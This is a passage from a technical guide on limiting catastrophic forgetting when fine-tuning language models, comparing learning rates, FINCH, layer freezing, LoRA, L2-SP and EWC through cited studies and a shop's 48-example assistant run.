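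They compared three ways of setting the learning rate. The ordinary runs used whichever rate did best on the new task. The low-rate runs used the highest rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points. FINCH, their own method, adjusts the rate during training, and its results are in the last column of the table. Each cell gives the new-task score in per cent, followed by the average change on four old tests in points. For Galician, the score is how often an AI judge preferred the fine-tuned model's language to the starting model's, adjusted for ties.

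| Task and model | Starting score | Ordinary rate | Low rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, Qwen3-4B | 53.5 | 83.5 (−9.6) | 65.8 (−1.5) | 83.3 (+0.1) |
| Invented authors, Llama-3-8B | 52.8 | 83.3 (−9.0) | 69.5 (−1.4) | 84.3 (−1.2) |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 29.2 | 62.5 (−10.9) | 56.7 (+0.6) | 65.0 (−1.6) |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 55.8 (−9.6) | 51.7 (−0.1) | 56.7 (+1.7) |
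| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 89.0 (−14.3) | 77.5 (−0.7) | 90.0 (−2.4) |
| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 50.0 | 97.0 (−8.5) | 94.0 (−1.8) | 98.5 (−0.5) |

With the low rate, Qwen kept only 12.3 of its 30 points of gain on the invented authors, while Llama kept 44 of its 47 on Galician. How much gain is lost at a low rate therefore depends heavily on what the model has to learn, and the loss was greatest for new facts. Joshi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they allowed at most 2 points of forgetting, plain fine-tuning still gained 34.6 points in chemistry, but its gain on the bar exam shrank from 23.3 points to 7.3.

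The shop wants to teach its assistant a tone and a refund policy. A low learning rate may be enough for the tone, which the assistant can probably already imitate, but not for the policy, which it can't already know. Putting the policy's details in the assistant's standing instructions would reduce how much it has to learn through training.

### Adjusting the rate to the loss

FINCH lowers the learning rate when the loss is high and raises it as the model learns. It rests on an upper limit for how much a single step can raise the loss on old data:

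rise in old loss ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants of the network. The derivation has three parts. A small change in the weights can alter the log-probability of an old answer by at most a constant times the size of the change, plus a smaller squared term. In plain gradient descent, that size is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The size of the gradient is at most a constant times √L, because the prediction errors that produce it are small when the model already predicts the batch well.

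To keep the main term, η · √L, the same at every step, FINCH sets

learning rate = base rate / √(average loss), but never above 5e-5

average loss = 0.9 × previous average + 0.1 × loss on the current batch

With a base rate of 1e-5, the learning rate is 5e-6 at an average loss of 4 and 1e-5 at an average loss of 1. It reaches the cap of 5e-5 when the average loss falls to 0.04. The developer still has to choose the base rate by trial. Every token keeps its full weight in the loss, so the model can still learn unfamiliar names.

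Prashant and colleagues report that FINCH reduced forgetting by 93%. They add up the average changes in all six rows of the table, which gives a total loss of 61.9 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 for FINCH. By the same sum, the low fixed rate loses 4.9 points, a reduction of 92%. FINCH's main advantage over the low rate is therefore that the model learns more, as it does in every row of the table. On the invented authors, FINCH also reduced the drop in Qwen's score on a truthfulness test from 13.9 points to 2.6.

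There are two reasons for caution. First, the ordinary runs used learning rates chosen only for new-task performance, a practice Joshi and colleagues criticise. Second, a fixed rate between the ordinary and the low one might have narrowed the gap, particularly if a developer were willing to lose 3 points instead of 2.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used a version of Adam. With Adam, a high loss doesn't by itself produce a larger step, so the limit doesn't directly apply. The method may work simply because it takes small steps at the start of training, when the loss is high and, according to Rofin and colleagues, the representations drift fastest.

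In the shop's run, FINCH would raise the learning rate later than the losses fall, because the initial value would still make up 53% of the average loss after the first epoch of six steps. This delay favors retention, but Prashant and colleagues didn't test such a short run.

### Image models and small datasets

*How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) recommended a low learning rate, such as 2e-5, to prevent catastrophic forgetting, and found that training failed to converge at 4e-4. Its evidence was the error rate on the new task, classifying film reviews, which doesn't directly measure how much earlier capability the model kept.

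Experiments on image classifiers suggest that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers on one variant of a standard photo collection, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on the other variants. A classifier pretrained on two billion images lost 38.1 points on average with plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.001, and 4.8 with a version of Adam at 1e-5. The optimiser also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rate's effect. Even with the smaller loss, this classifier was among the two that held up worst. In a separate experiment, severe forgetting occurred even at a much lower rate.

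The same researchers found that fine-tuning on fewer images caused more forgetting at every learning rate and number of epochs they tried. Bethune and colleagues found the opposite for language models, where more data led to more forgetting. They stopped each run when the loss on held-out text was lowest, which may explain part of the difference. The image result comes from one family of models, but it is a reason not to assume that a run on 48 examples is harmless because it is small.

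*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) also found, in image models, that lower learning rates gave worse results on the new task under a fixed computing budget. However, corrupting the images reduced scores by a smaller percentage at lower rates than at higher ones.

### Batch size and number of passes

Smaller batches give more updates in the same number of epochs. In Joshi and colleagues' sweep, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task without extra forgetting, as long as the learning rate was below the point where severe forgetting began. Above that point, the effect of batch size varied from task to task. Small batches are therefore one way to get the extra updates that a low learning rate requires.

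This matters more for the shop than for any of these studies. The shop's run takes 18 steps, while the shortest runs in the sweep, on the bar exam with batches of 64, took about 47, and the chosen bar-exam run took 188. At the same low learning rate, the shop's model may learn too little. Cutting the batch size from 8 to 2 would give 72 steps in three epochs, and a batch size of 1 would give 144. Joshi and colleagues didn't test batches smaller than 16, so this is an extrapolation, and the shop should check that training on one or two replies at a time is stable.

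Adding passes helps less than raising the learning rate. A third epoch of chemistry training at a low rate brought a small further gain and hardly changed retention, but the total gain was still smaller than from two epochs at a higher rate. If the rate is too high, even stopping after the first epoch may be too late to prevent forgetting, since severe forgetting began early in training in Joshi and colleagues' high-rate runs. It makes sense to choose the rate first and then use it to compare two, three and five epochs.

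### Warning signs that failed

Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the weights moved, measuring the movement in three ways, both absolutely and relative to the weights' size. Neither the loss nor the movement differed noticeably between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it, so neither showed which settings were doing damage. This agrees with Shiromani's finding that the direction of an update matters far more than its size.

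Similarity of internal representations is not a reliable guide either. Centred kernel alignment, a measure of this similarity, gave an early sign of forgetting in CLIP, but Rofin and colleagues found it too noisy during fine-tuning and used their angle instead.

Limiting the size of the gradients doesn't make a high learning rate safe. Prashant and colleagues lowered the usual limit of 1 to 0.01 when training on the invented authors, and Qwen's average drop on old tests only shrank from 9.6 points to 8.3. With a limit of 0.0001, the drop was still 4.6 points, and almost all the gain from fine-tuning was gone. This is probably because Adam cancels much of any uniform reduction in the gradients. For now, developers have to test the old abilities themselves.

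### Searching with few trials

Testing 21 settings on nine abilities is a lot of work, so Joshi and colleagues propose a shorter search:

1. Use the smallest batch size and start with the middle learning rate, 3e-5 in their list of seven.
2. If the average loss on old abilities is more than 2 points, try a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time until no rates are left.
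3. Take the tested setting with the best joint score and try the next larger batch size at the same rate. If the score improves, repeat the search at that batch size; if not, stop.

The search needs three trials to choose among seven learning rates and one more to choose the batch size. For example, it may try 3e-5, then 1e-5 or 5e-5, then a neighbour of that second rate. Applied afterwards to the results of a 21-trial sweep, the search found the best joint score for chemistry and tool use in 4 trials. For the bar exam, it fell 2.72 points short of the best joint score because the 2-point rule steered it away from the high learning rate that produced that score.

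Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants. The joint score gives a point of gain the same weight as a point of average loss, so choosing by it allowed a loss of 9.9 points on the bar exam. The alternative is a forgetting budget, where the developer sets the largest acceptable loss and picks the setting with the most gain within it. A budget suits the shop better because its customers expect correct arithmetic as well as polite refund replies. The budget should apply to each important ability separately. If French fell by 18 points and eight other abilities stayed the same, the average would fall by only 2.

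Developers can also use fewer tests, because most of the abilities rose and fell together across settings. Joshi and colleagues tried all 84 ways of choosing three of the nine abilities. For chemistry, 23 of these trios led to the same settings as the full set. From the 23, they picked general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal test, which also led to the same settings as the full set for tool use and the bar exam. With any of the other 22 trios, the joint score would have been at most 1.4 points worse.

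French and spreadsheet formulas weren't among the nine abilities, so their scores may not rise and fall with mathematics scores. The shop could test only written arithmetic, French and refusals during the search, then run its full set of tests on the model it chooses.

### Choosing without a validation set

The search depends on measuring the gain on the new task. Joshi and colleagues had 100 validation questions for chemistry and 230 for the bar exam, but the shop has only 48 replies and wants to train on all of them, so its gain is hard to measure. Its retention tests are unaffected because they don't use the replies.

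One solution is cross-validation. The shop divides the replies into six groups of eight, trains on five groups and tests on the sixth, and repeats this until it has tested on every group. Replies that share a template should go into the same group, or the model can score well by copying templates from training. Each run has 40 training replies and takes 15 steps at the original batch size. Comparing four settings takes 24 runs, or 360 steps, which is fewer than the single tool-use run takes with batches of 16.

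Even so, the measured approval rate will be rough. If staff approve 80% of the 48 test replies, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 48), or 5.8 points, so a difference of a few points between settings could easily be chance. It helps to test every setting on the same customer messages. It also helps to compare the loss on the held-out replies, which uses every token instead of one verdict per reply. The shop can also write new customer messages and have staff compare the answers without knowing which setting produced them.

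When the shop can't tell two learning rates apart on the new task, it should take the one with better retention, which will usually be the lower. In Joshi and colleagues' sweep, on some tasks, rates that scored within 3 points of the best on the new task caused anything from mild to severe forgetting, and the shop can't measure differences that small. The chosen rate still has to clearly beat the starting model on refund questions. If no rate within the budget does, the shop can try smaller batches or more epochs next.

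Low rates also make the rounding problem more likely, so the shop should check that the stored weights have changed. It can then train on all 48 replies at the chosen setting. With the same batch size and number of epochs, this final run takes 20% more steps than the cross-validation runs, so the shop needs to test retention again after it, preferably with several seeds.

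## Freezing the backbone and training fewer weights

A low learning rate limits how far each weight can move. A developer can also freeze most of the weights, holding them fixed, and train only the rest. The frozen part is usually the backbone, the pretrained body of the network. How much earlier capability this preserves depends on which weights can still change and whether the old tasks rely on them.

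### Training only a new output layer

Suppose the shop also wants to sort incoming messages into refunds, deliveries and complaints. It can run each message through the starting model, take the last layer's list of numbers, and train a new output layer, or head, that turns the list into three scores. If the list has 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,096 × 3 = 12,288 weights. This training leaves the backbone and the original output layer untouched, so the assistant's French and arithmetic can't change.

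This guarantee holds only if the new head is separate. If the shop trained the existing output layer on its 48 replies, any answer could change even with a frozen backbone, because the model uses the same layer to produce the words of the French replies.

An experiment in Pandey's *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) may show a small loss of this kind. Pandey trained BERT on four classification tasks in turn, and accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 3.1 points on average even with all 12 layers frozen. The number of trained weights, 592,000, matches the size of one two-way classifier plus the pooling layer that feeds it, so training on later tasks apparently overwrote weights that the earlier tasks still relied on.

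A separate head can only use what the backbone already computes. It can sort the shop's messages, but training it won't make the assistant write in the shop's tone.

### Why a random head can damage the backbone

Many developers add a new head and then train the whole network, as they did with BERT. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues argued in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that this harms the backbone when the head starts from random weights.

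A model with three weights shows how. It has two feature weights, b₁ and b₂, and a head weight v:

output = v × (b₁ · x₁ + b₂ · x₂)

Suppose the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has already found ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The model is then correct if v = 2. The training data is a single input, (1, 0), with target 2.

If only v can change, it rises to 2 and the model is right on every input. If v starts at 0 and all three weights train together in very small steps, v and b₁ both grow until their product is 2. Such steps keep b₁² − v² at its initial value of 1, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The weight b₂ doesn't change, because x₂ is zero in the training data. The model therefore fits its training example perfectly but outputs 1.25 instead of 2 on the input (0, 1). Stopping earlier would make this error larger, because v grows throughout training.

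To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues train the head alone first and then the whole network. In the example, v is already 2 when full training starts, so the error is zero and the features don't change.

They tested this by training image classifiers on one kind of image, such as sketches, and measuring their accuracy on others, such as photographs and paintings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

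| What they trained | Images like the training data | Different kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On a dataset of 17 animal categories, training the head first made the backbone's features move 17 to 19 times less. But the accuracy figures measure the new task on unfamiliar images, not the backbone's earlier tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about forgetting. The training sets were also large, with at least 20,000 images. For very small ones, Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training only the head could beat training everything, though training everything did better on all 11 datasets once each category had more than about 30 examples.

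A language model fine-tuned to write text usually keeps its trained output layer, so the shop's run on 48 replies has no random head to cause this damage. The argument would apply if the shop added its message sorter and trained the backbone along with it. It may also apply when a developer adds vocabulary entries with untrained weights. Both cases are extrapolations, because Kumar and colleagues tested only image models.

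### Freezing some of the layers

Developers who need more than a new head often train the top few layers as well. The frozen layers below process every input exactly as before, but the trained layers can change any of the model's outputs.

Pandey compared several versions of this on BERT, with three seeds each:

| Part of BERT trained | Trained weights | Average loss on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
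| Top two layers | 14.8 million | 14.8 |
| Top layer | 7.7 million | 13.2 |
| Top layer without its attention weights | 5.3 million | 5.2 |
| No layers, only pooling and classifier | 0.59 million | 3.1 |

In separate runs, training the whole model lost 19.9 points, so training only two of the 12 layers still caused about three quarters of that loss. Pandey concludes that forgetting drops sharply once more than about 95% of the weights are frozen. However, freezing one particular component cut the loss from 13.2 to 5.2, so the percentage may not be what matters. Pandey also lists these losses without the matching gains, so the models that forgot less may simply have learned less.

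For a model that writes text, it may work better to freeze the top layers instead. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has 28 layers. Training only the last five layers taught it little and caused little forgetting. Freezing those five and training the first 23 taught it about as much as training all 28, with much less forgetting. This fits the earlier BERT result in which restoring the upper layers brought back the old ability. However, the LLaVA-OneVision result comes from one model and one order of tasks. Freezing the top layers also doesn't guarantee that any output will stay the same, because the inputs to those layers change.

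### Training one component in every layer

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention gathers information from other tokens, and a small network called the MLP then processes each token separately. Zhu and colleagues compared the effects of training only some of the weights in these parts.

The models learned five skills in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. Each skill had between about 6,000 and 36,000 training examples, at least 125 times as many as the shop has. Eight separate benchmarks measured the models' earlier abilities. The results for LLaVA-OneVision are in percentage points, averaged over three task orders.

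| Part of the language model trained | Average gain on each new skill | Change on the eight benchmarks after all five skills |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, both parts | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| MLP | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLP without its last matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Attention without its last matrix | +14.9 | +0.2 |

The last matrix of the MLP writes the result back into the running list of numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Freezing this matrix reduced the gain by only 0.6 points and avoided most of the forgetting. Training only the attention weights preserved slightly more earlier capability, but the model also learned less, which may explain part of this method's advantage in the table.

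Two further results address this doubt. When the model learned only to count, training the whole language model raised its counting score by 16.3 points but lowered its score on the eight benchmarks by 7.7. Attention-only training gained 15.2 points on counting and lost 0.2 on the benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-VL, another image-and-text model, whole-model training gained an average of 16.8 points over all five skills but lost 24.6 on the benchmarks, while attention-only training gained 16.1 on the skills and 0.6 on the benchmarks. Attention-only training protected a third model, LLaVA-NeXT, less well, and its benchmark score fell by 7.7 points.

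Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the forgetting to models answering other tasks in the format of the new one. For example, a model whose MLP changed during training on counting might describe a photograph of boots by saying how many there were. To measure this bias, the researchers had models caption 100 ordinary pictures and recorded the probability of number words at each position. This probability rose sharply when the whole language model or the MLP was trainable, but stayed near its starting value when only attention was trainable. Models with a stronger bias towards numbers also scored lower on the eight benchmarks.

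The table probably overstates the benefit of freezing. Within each model, Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every part of the language model, and the previous section's sweeps suggest that whole-model training might have caused much less forgetting at a lower rate.

The large losses also built up over five tasks. When the whole language model was trained on each skill separately, starting from the original model each time, it lost only 2.8 points on average. The shop plans only one run, so attention-only training has less forgetting to prevent. It also can't guarantee that earlier capabilities are kept, because the attention weights help process every prompt and changing them can alter any answer.

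### LoRA's small correction

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weight matrix W in place and trains a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

new W = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. At rank 256, they would have about 2.1 million, an eighth as many as W. Most software also multiplies BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting the developer chooses.

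Although LoRA trains few numbers, the product BA can change every entry of W. For an input x, the correction adds B(Ax) to W's output. A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. The correction is certain to be zero only if x is at right angles to all 8 rows of A, which a real input almost never is. While the correction is switched on, it can therefore affect the assistant's French and arithmetic as well as its refund replies.

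Switching off LoRA's correction restores the starting model exactly, as long as the developer has kept W. The shop could switch the correction on for refund conversations and off for all others, if it can reliably tell them apart. With full-parameter fine-tuning, the shop would have to keep two complete models to do the same, which would take much more memory. LoRA also avoids the random-head problem, because B starts at zero, so training begins from the starting model's own outputs.

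### Whether LoRA forgets less

The best-known comparison of LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on large collections of programming and mathematics questions, and searched separately for each method's best learning rate. LoRA's best rates were about ten times those of full-parameter fine-tuning. They measured earlier ability as the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

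After four epochs of training on programming questions, LoRA solved 35.8% of the test problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. Full-parameter fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best, but its score on tests of earlier capabilities fell to 41.4%, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64.

Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will naturally forget less, so the useful comparison is between methods that have learned equally well. For programming, LoRA at rank 256 matched full-parameter fine-tuning's score of 49.8% and forgot less. For mathematics, the two methods' best scores were 63.4% and 64.2%, and full-parameter fine-tuning offered a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting. However, the researchers searched for the settings that performed best on the new task. A lower learning rate might have reduced the forgetting from full-parameter fine-tuning with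 little loss of performance on that task, as it did in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) also compared the methods at equal new-task accuracy, training RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on six classification tasks. LoRA forgot less on all six. When they raised LoRA's learning rate, though, it forgot more than full-parameter fine-tuning without becoming more accurate.

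Shuttleworth and colleagues traced LoRA's forgetting to particular directions in the weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which takes the input's component along one direction and outputs a multiple of it along another. LoRA often added strong parts whose directions were unlike any in the original matrix, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. Full-parameter fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing parts.

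To test whether the intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Forgetting got worse when they instead weakened an original part of similar strength. The number of intruders grew with the size of the dataset before levelling off, so a run on 48 examples may create few, but the experiments didn't include a dataset that small.

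### Studies that disagree

When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, its performance on the earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full-parameter fine-tuning. Pandey's four-task runs on BERT seem to show the opposite, with an average drop of 0.6 points for LoRA and 19.9 for full-parameter fine-tuning.

Pandey's LoRA models had much less accuracy to lose than the fully fine-tuned ones. Pandey reports a final average accuracy of 64.5% for full-parameter fine-tuning and 59.5% for LoRA. Adding back the losses gives averages right after training of about 79% and 60%. Always choosing the most common label would also score about 60% on these four tests, so LoRA had apparently learned very little. Pandey used a learning rate of 2e-5 for both methods, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA often needed 5e-5 to 5e-4. When Pandey added two more tasks, LoRA's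 average loss was 5.6 points, but accuracy on one task fell by more than 35.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, describe a clearer case of a model that kept old facts because it failed to learn the new skill. They pretrained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them to combine two facts, for example to give the birthday of someone's closest friend. With LoRA, the models still answered at least 93% of the single-fact questions but at most 8% of the combined ones. With full-parameter fine-tuning, they learned to answer combined questions about the people used in training, but showed catastrophic forgetting for a group left out of the fine-tuning.

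How much LoRA forgets also varies when it does learn the new task. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning both reached about 93% accuracy on one task, but LoRA had the higher forgetting score (6.6 against 5.3). On another task, LoRA was more accurate (90.1% against 87.6%) and forgot less (0.4 against 2.7). A version of LoRA that starts from the weakest parts of the original matrix cut the forgetting score on the first task to 2.1, with slightly higher accuracy. How a developer sets up LoRA can therefore matter more than the choice between LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full-parameter fine-tuning.

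Other researchers assume that ordinary LoRA causes too much forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial drop in earlier abilities, and a penalty on LoRA's weights made that drop about 4 points smaller. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, found that LoRA's correction grew stronger during training while performance on pretraining text declined. They therefore cap the strength of each part of the correction, based on the strengths in the original matrix. Their theoretical argument for the cap is weak because it relies on the direction of change that matters least to the old task, and in a large network, moving the weights in that direction may have almost no effect.

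A model trained with LoRA on a few thousand examples can lose little on popular benchmarks. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, taught Qwen3-8B to write programs in FORM, a specialist language for physics calculations. The model trained on 4,633 examples for five epochs at a learning rate of 2e-4, with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits. It then gave exactly the right output on 97.7% of 664 fully specified tasks, and lost 2.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 on school mathematics. There was no full-parameter run for comparison, so we can't tell whether LoRA kept these losses small. It doesn't always do so, since a model's school mathematics score collapsed in Mai's experiment after training with a form of LoRA.

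If the shop tries LoRA, it should search a higher range of learning rates than for full-parameter fine-tuning, and compare the two methods at settings that improve the refund replies equally. With only 18 steps and a correction that starts at zero, a low rate could leave the model almost unchanged, preserving its French but barely improving its refund replies.

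## Penalising distance from the starting model

A developer can let all the weights change, instead of freezing some, and add to the loss a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting values. This requires a copy of the starting weights but no old training data.

### Distance with and without importance

The simplest penalty is the squared distance from the starting weights. Researchers call it L2-SP, with SP for "starting point":

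total loss = new loss + (λ/2) · Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Here wᵢ⁰ is the starting value of weight i, and λ is the penalty's strength, which the developer chooses. According to *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026), the method goes back to a 2018 paper by Li and colleagues.

L2-SP treats all weights alike, although the old tasks depend far more on some than on others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, multiplies each squared distance by an estimate Fᵢ of how important the weight is to the old tasks:

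total loss = new loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Suppose a model has two weights, both at zero, and the new task needs them to sum to 1. Their importance to the old task is 10 and 0.1, so moving them raises the old loss by ½ · (10 · w₁² + 0.1 · w₂²). L2-SP takes the shortest route, moving both to 0.5, which raises the old loss by ½ · (2.5 + 0.025), or about 1.26. EWC moves each weight in inverse proportion to its importance, to about 0.01 and 0.99, and the old loss rises by only 0.05. EWC moves the weights further from the start (a distance of 0.99 instead of 0.71), but nearly all the movement is in the less important weight.

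### Where the importance figures come from

EWC measures importance by the Fisher information. For one weight, this is the average squared slope of the log-probability that the model gives to an answer:

Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ ln p(answer) / ∂wᵢ )²

The average runs over old inputs and answers drawn from the model's own probabilities. It is large if a slight change in the weight would alter those probabilities a lot.

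In a simplified version of the model that gives "no" a probability of 0.9 when asked if 91 is prime, a single weight w sets this probability as 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The slope of the log-probability with respect to w is 0.1 for "no" and −0.9 for "yes", so F = 0.9 · 0.1² + 0.1 · 0.9² = 0.09. Many developers calculate F using only the answers recorded in a dataset, which gives the empirical Fisher. If the recorded answer is "no", the estimate is 0.1² = 0.01, a ninth of the true value. A larger λ can make up for this only if the estimates for all weights are too small by the same factor.

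The squared distance in the penalty is also an approximation. The slope of a smooth loss is zero at its minimum, so for small movements away from there, the loss rises with the square of the distance, at a rate set by its curvature. EWC uses the Fisher information in place of the curvature. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as a Laplace approximation around the old optimum. An assistant is rarely at an exact minimum for whatever old data the developer picks. But ½ · F · (distance)² also approximates the KL divergence from the starting model, which is zero at the start whether or not the old loss is at a minimum there.

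The approximation is good for small changes. Lowering the probability of "no" from 0.9 to 0.85 requires moving the weight by 0.46, and the formula gives 0.0096 nats, while the exact divergence is 0.0109. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 requires moving the weight by 1.79, and the formula gives 0.14 nats instead of 0.23, so the penalty is more than a third too low.

EWC usually keeps only one number per weight, which ignores how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to the others. Suppose two weights both move from 0 to 0.5. At λ = 1, EWC's penalty is 2.5 whether the old loss is 5 · (w₁ − w₂)², which the move leaves unchanged, or 5 · (w₁ + w₂)², which it raises by 5. Storing a number for every pair of weights would fix this, but a model with 8 billion weights has far too many pairs to store.

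### Weight decay and early stopping

Most optimisers for language models offer weight decay, which resembles L2-SP but pulls towards zero. When a program applies them separately from Adam's own step, the two differ only in their target:

L2-SP: new w = w − learning rate × λ × (w − w⁰)

weight decay: new w = w − learning rate × λ × w

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, compared a pull towards the starting weights with weight decay. They took a small transformer (12.6 million weights) trained on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The pull towards the starting weights delayed or prevented the decay of the model's internal representations of the unused rules, while strong weight decay made these representations decay sooner. Neither changed how quickly the model stopped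 using those rules in its output, because it stopped long before the effect of either had built up.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), ordinary L2 regularisation also increased forgetting in an image-reconstruction network. The network was learning one part of an image at a time, and forgetting probably increased because the easiest way to shrink the weights was to reconstruct the other parts less well.

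Weight decay has almost no effect in the shop's run. With a decay of 0.02 and a learning rate of 1e-5, 18 steps shrink each weight by about 0.0004%. A weak L2-SP penalty also has little effect. At λ = 10, each step removes 0.01% of the distance the weights have moved so far, and they end up only 0.1% closer to their starting values. At λ = 10,000, a weight that Adam pushes steadily in one direction would move 8.5 times the learning rate instead of 18 times, but halving the learning rate would have much the same effect.

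A short run is itself a kind of penalty, as a loss with a single weight shows. Let the loss have curvature h and its minimum at distance d from the starting weight. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η covers, in t steps, a distance of

d · (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ)

whereas training to the end with L2-SP covers

d · h / (h + λ)

In a short run of t steps, the weights move roughly d · ηht from the starting model. With a strong penalty, they settle roughly d · h/λ from it. Stopping after t steps therefore acts like a penalty with λ ≈ 1/(ηt). If h and d are both 1 and η is 0.01, 18 steps cover 0.165 of the distance. A penalty of 5.0 has the same effect, and the rule gives 5.6. For 18 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5, the rule gives about 5,600, which explains why adding λ = 10 changes so little.

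The equivalence between early stopping and L2-SP is weaker with Adam, which moves weights with small gradients about as far as those with large ones. Stopping Adam early limits how far each weight can move separately, to about the learning rate times the number of steps. Early stopping needs no extra memory, but like L2-SP it doesn't account for how much each weight matters to earlier capabilities, and it also limits how much the model learns from the new data. At a high learning rate, the model can lose earlier capabilities before training stops.

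### L2-SP on new text

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean text, about 1,600 times as much as the shop has. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. L2-SP reduced forgetting by 64.3%, but the model also learned 15.4% less Korean.

In runs on a second model, OLMo-2-1B, that also included 1% replay, penalty strengths of 0.1, 1 and 10 removed 0.5%, 5.8% and 42.0% of the remaining forgetting. They reduced learning by 0.1%, 0.3% and 3.1%. A developer who tested only the first two strengths might have concluded that the method doesn't work.

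Han and colleagues argue that L2-SP reduces learning because it restrains harmful and useful weight changes alike. They traced much of the forgetting to the output layer's weights for tokens that rarely or never appeared in the Korean text. Every training step pushes down the scores of absent tokens. The gradients are tiny but keep the same sign, and Adam turns them into full-sized steps. Raising ε, the constant that prevents division by zero in Adam's formula, from 1e-8 to 1e-4 for the output layer alone makes these weights change more slowly. On Qwen, this removed 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing learning.

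The benefit depends on the data. With English instruction data, which shares its vocabulary with the old tests, the same change removed only 6–15% of the forgetting in three models. The shop's replies are also in English, but 48 of them leave out most of the vocabulary, including nearly all French words. The shop could easily try raising ε, though the result for such a short run is uncertain.

A developer can also apply the pull only occasionally. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) average the current weights with the starting weights several times during training. Under plain gradient descent, averaging after every step is equivalent to L2-SP with an adjusted learning rate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and then on law. A stronger pull raised final mathematics accuracy from 69.9% to 73.0% and lowered law accuracy from 91.2% to 88.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning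 at a carefully chosen lower learning rate came close to their method, so a penalty should have to beat that baseline, not just a run at a high learning rate.

### EWC on translation

The most thorough recent test of EWC is *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, by Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned two Llama assistants on about a million translation examples per run, at a learning rate of 1e-6, and compared EWC with ten other methods on the smaller model. The general score averages eight tests, including mathematics, programming and instruction following. The translation score is COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

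| Model and languages | EWC strength λ | General score before | General score after, plain / EWC | Translation score after, plain / EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, Amharic to English | 100 | 44.9 | 38.6 / 42.4 | 71.5 / 70.9 |
| 1 billion, Arabic to English | 1,000 | 44.9 | 36.8 / 44.0 | 84.3 / 83.3 |
| 1 billion, Spanish to English | 1,000 | 44.9 | 37.9 / 44.2 | 86.2 / 85.9 |
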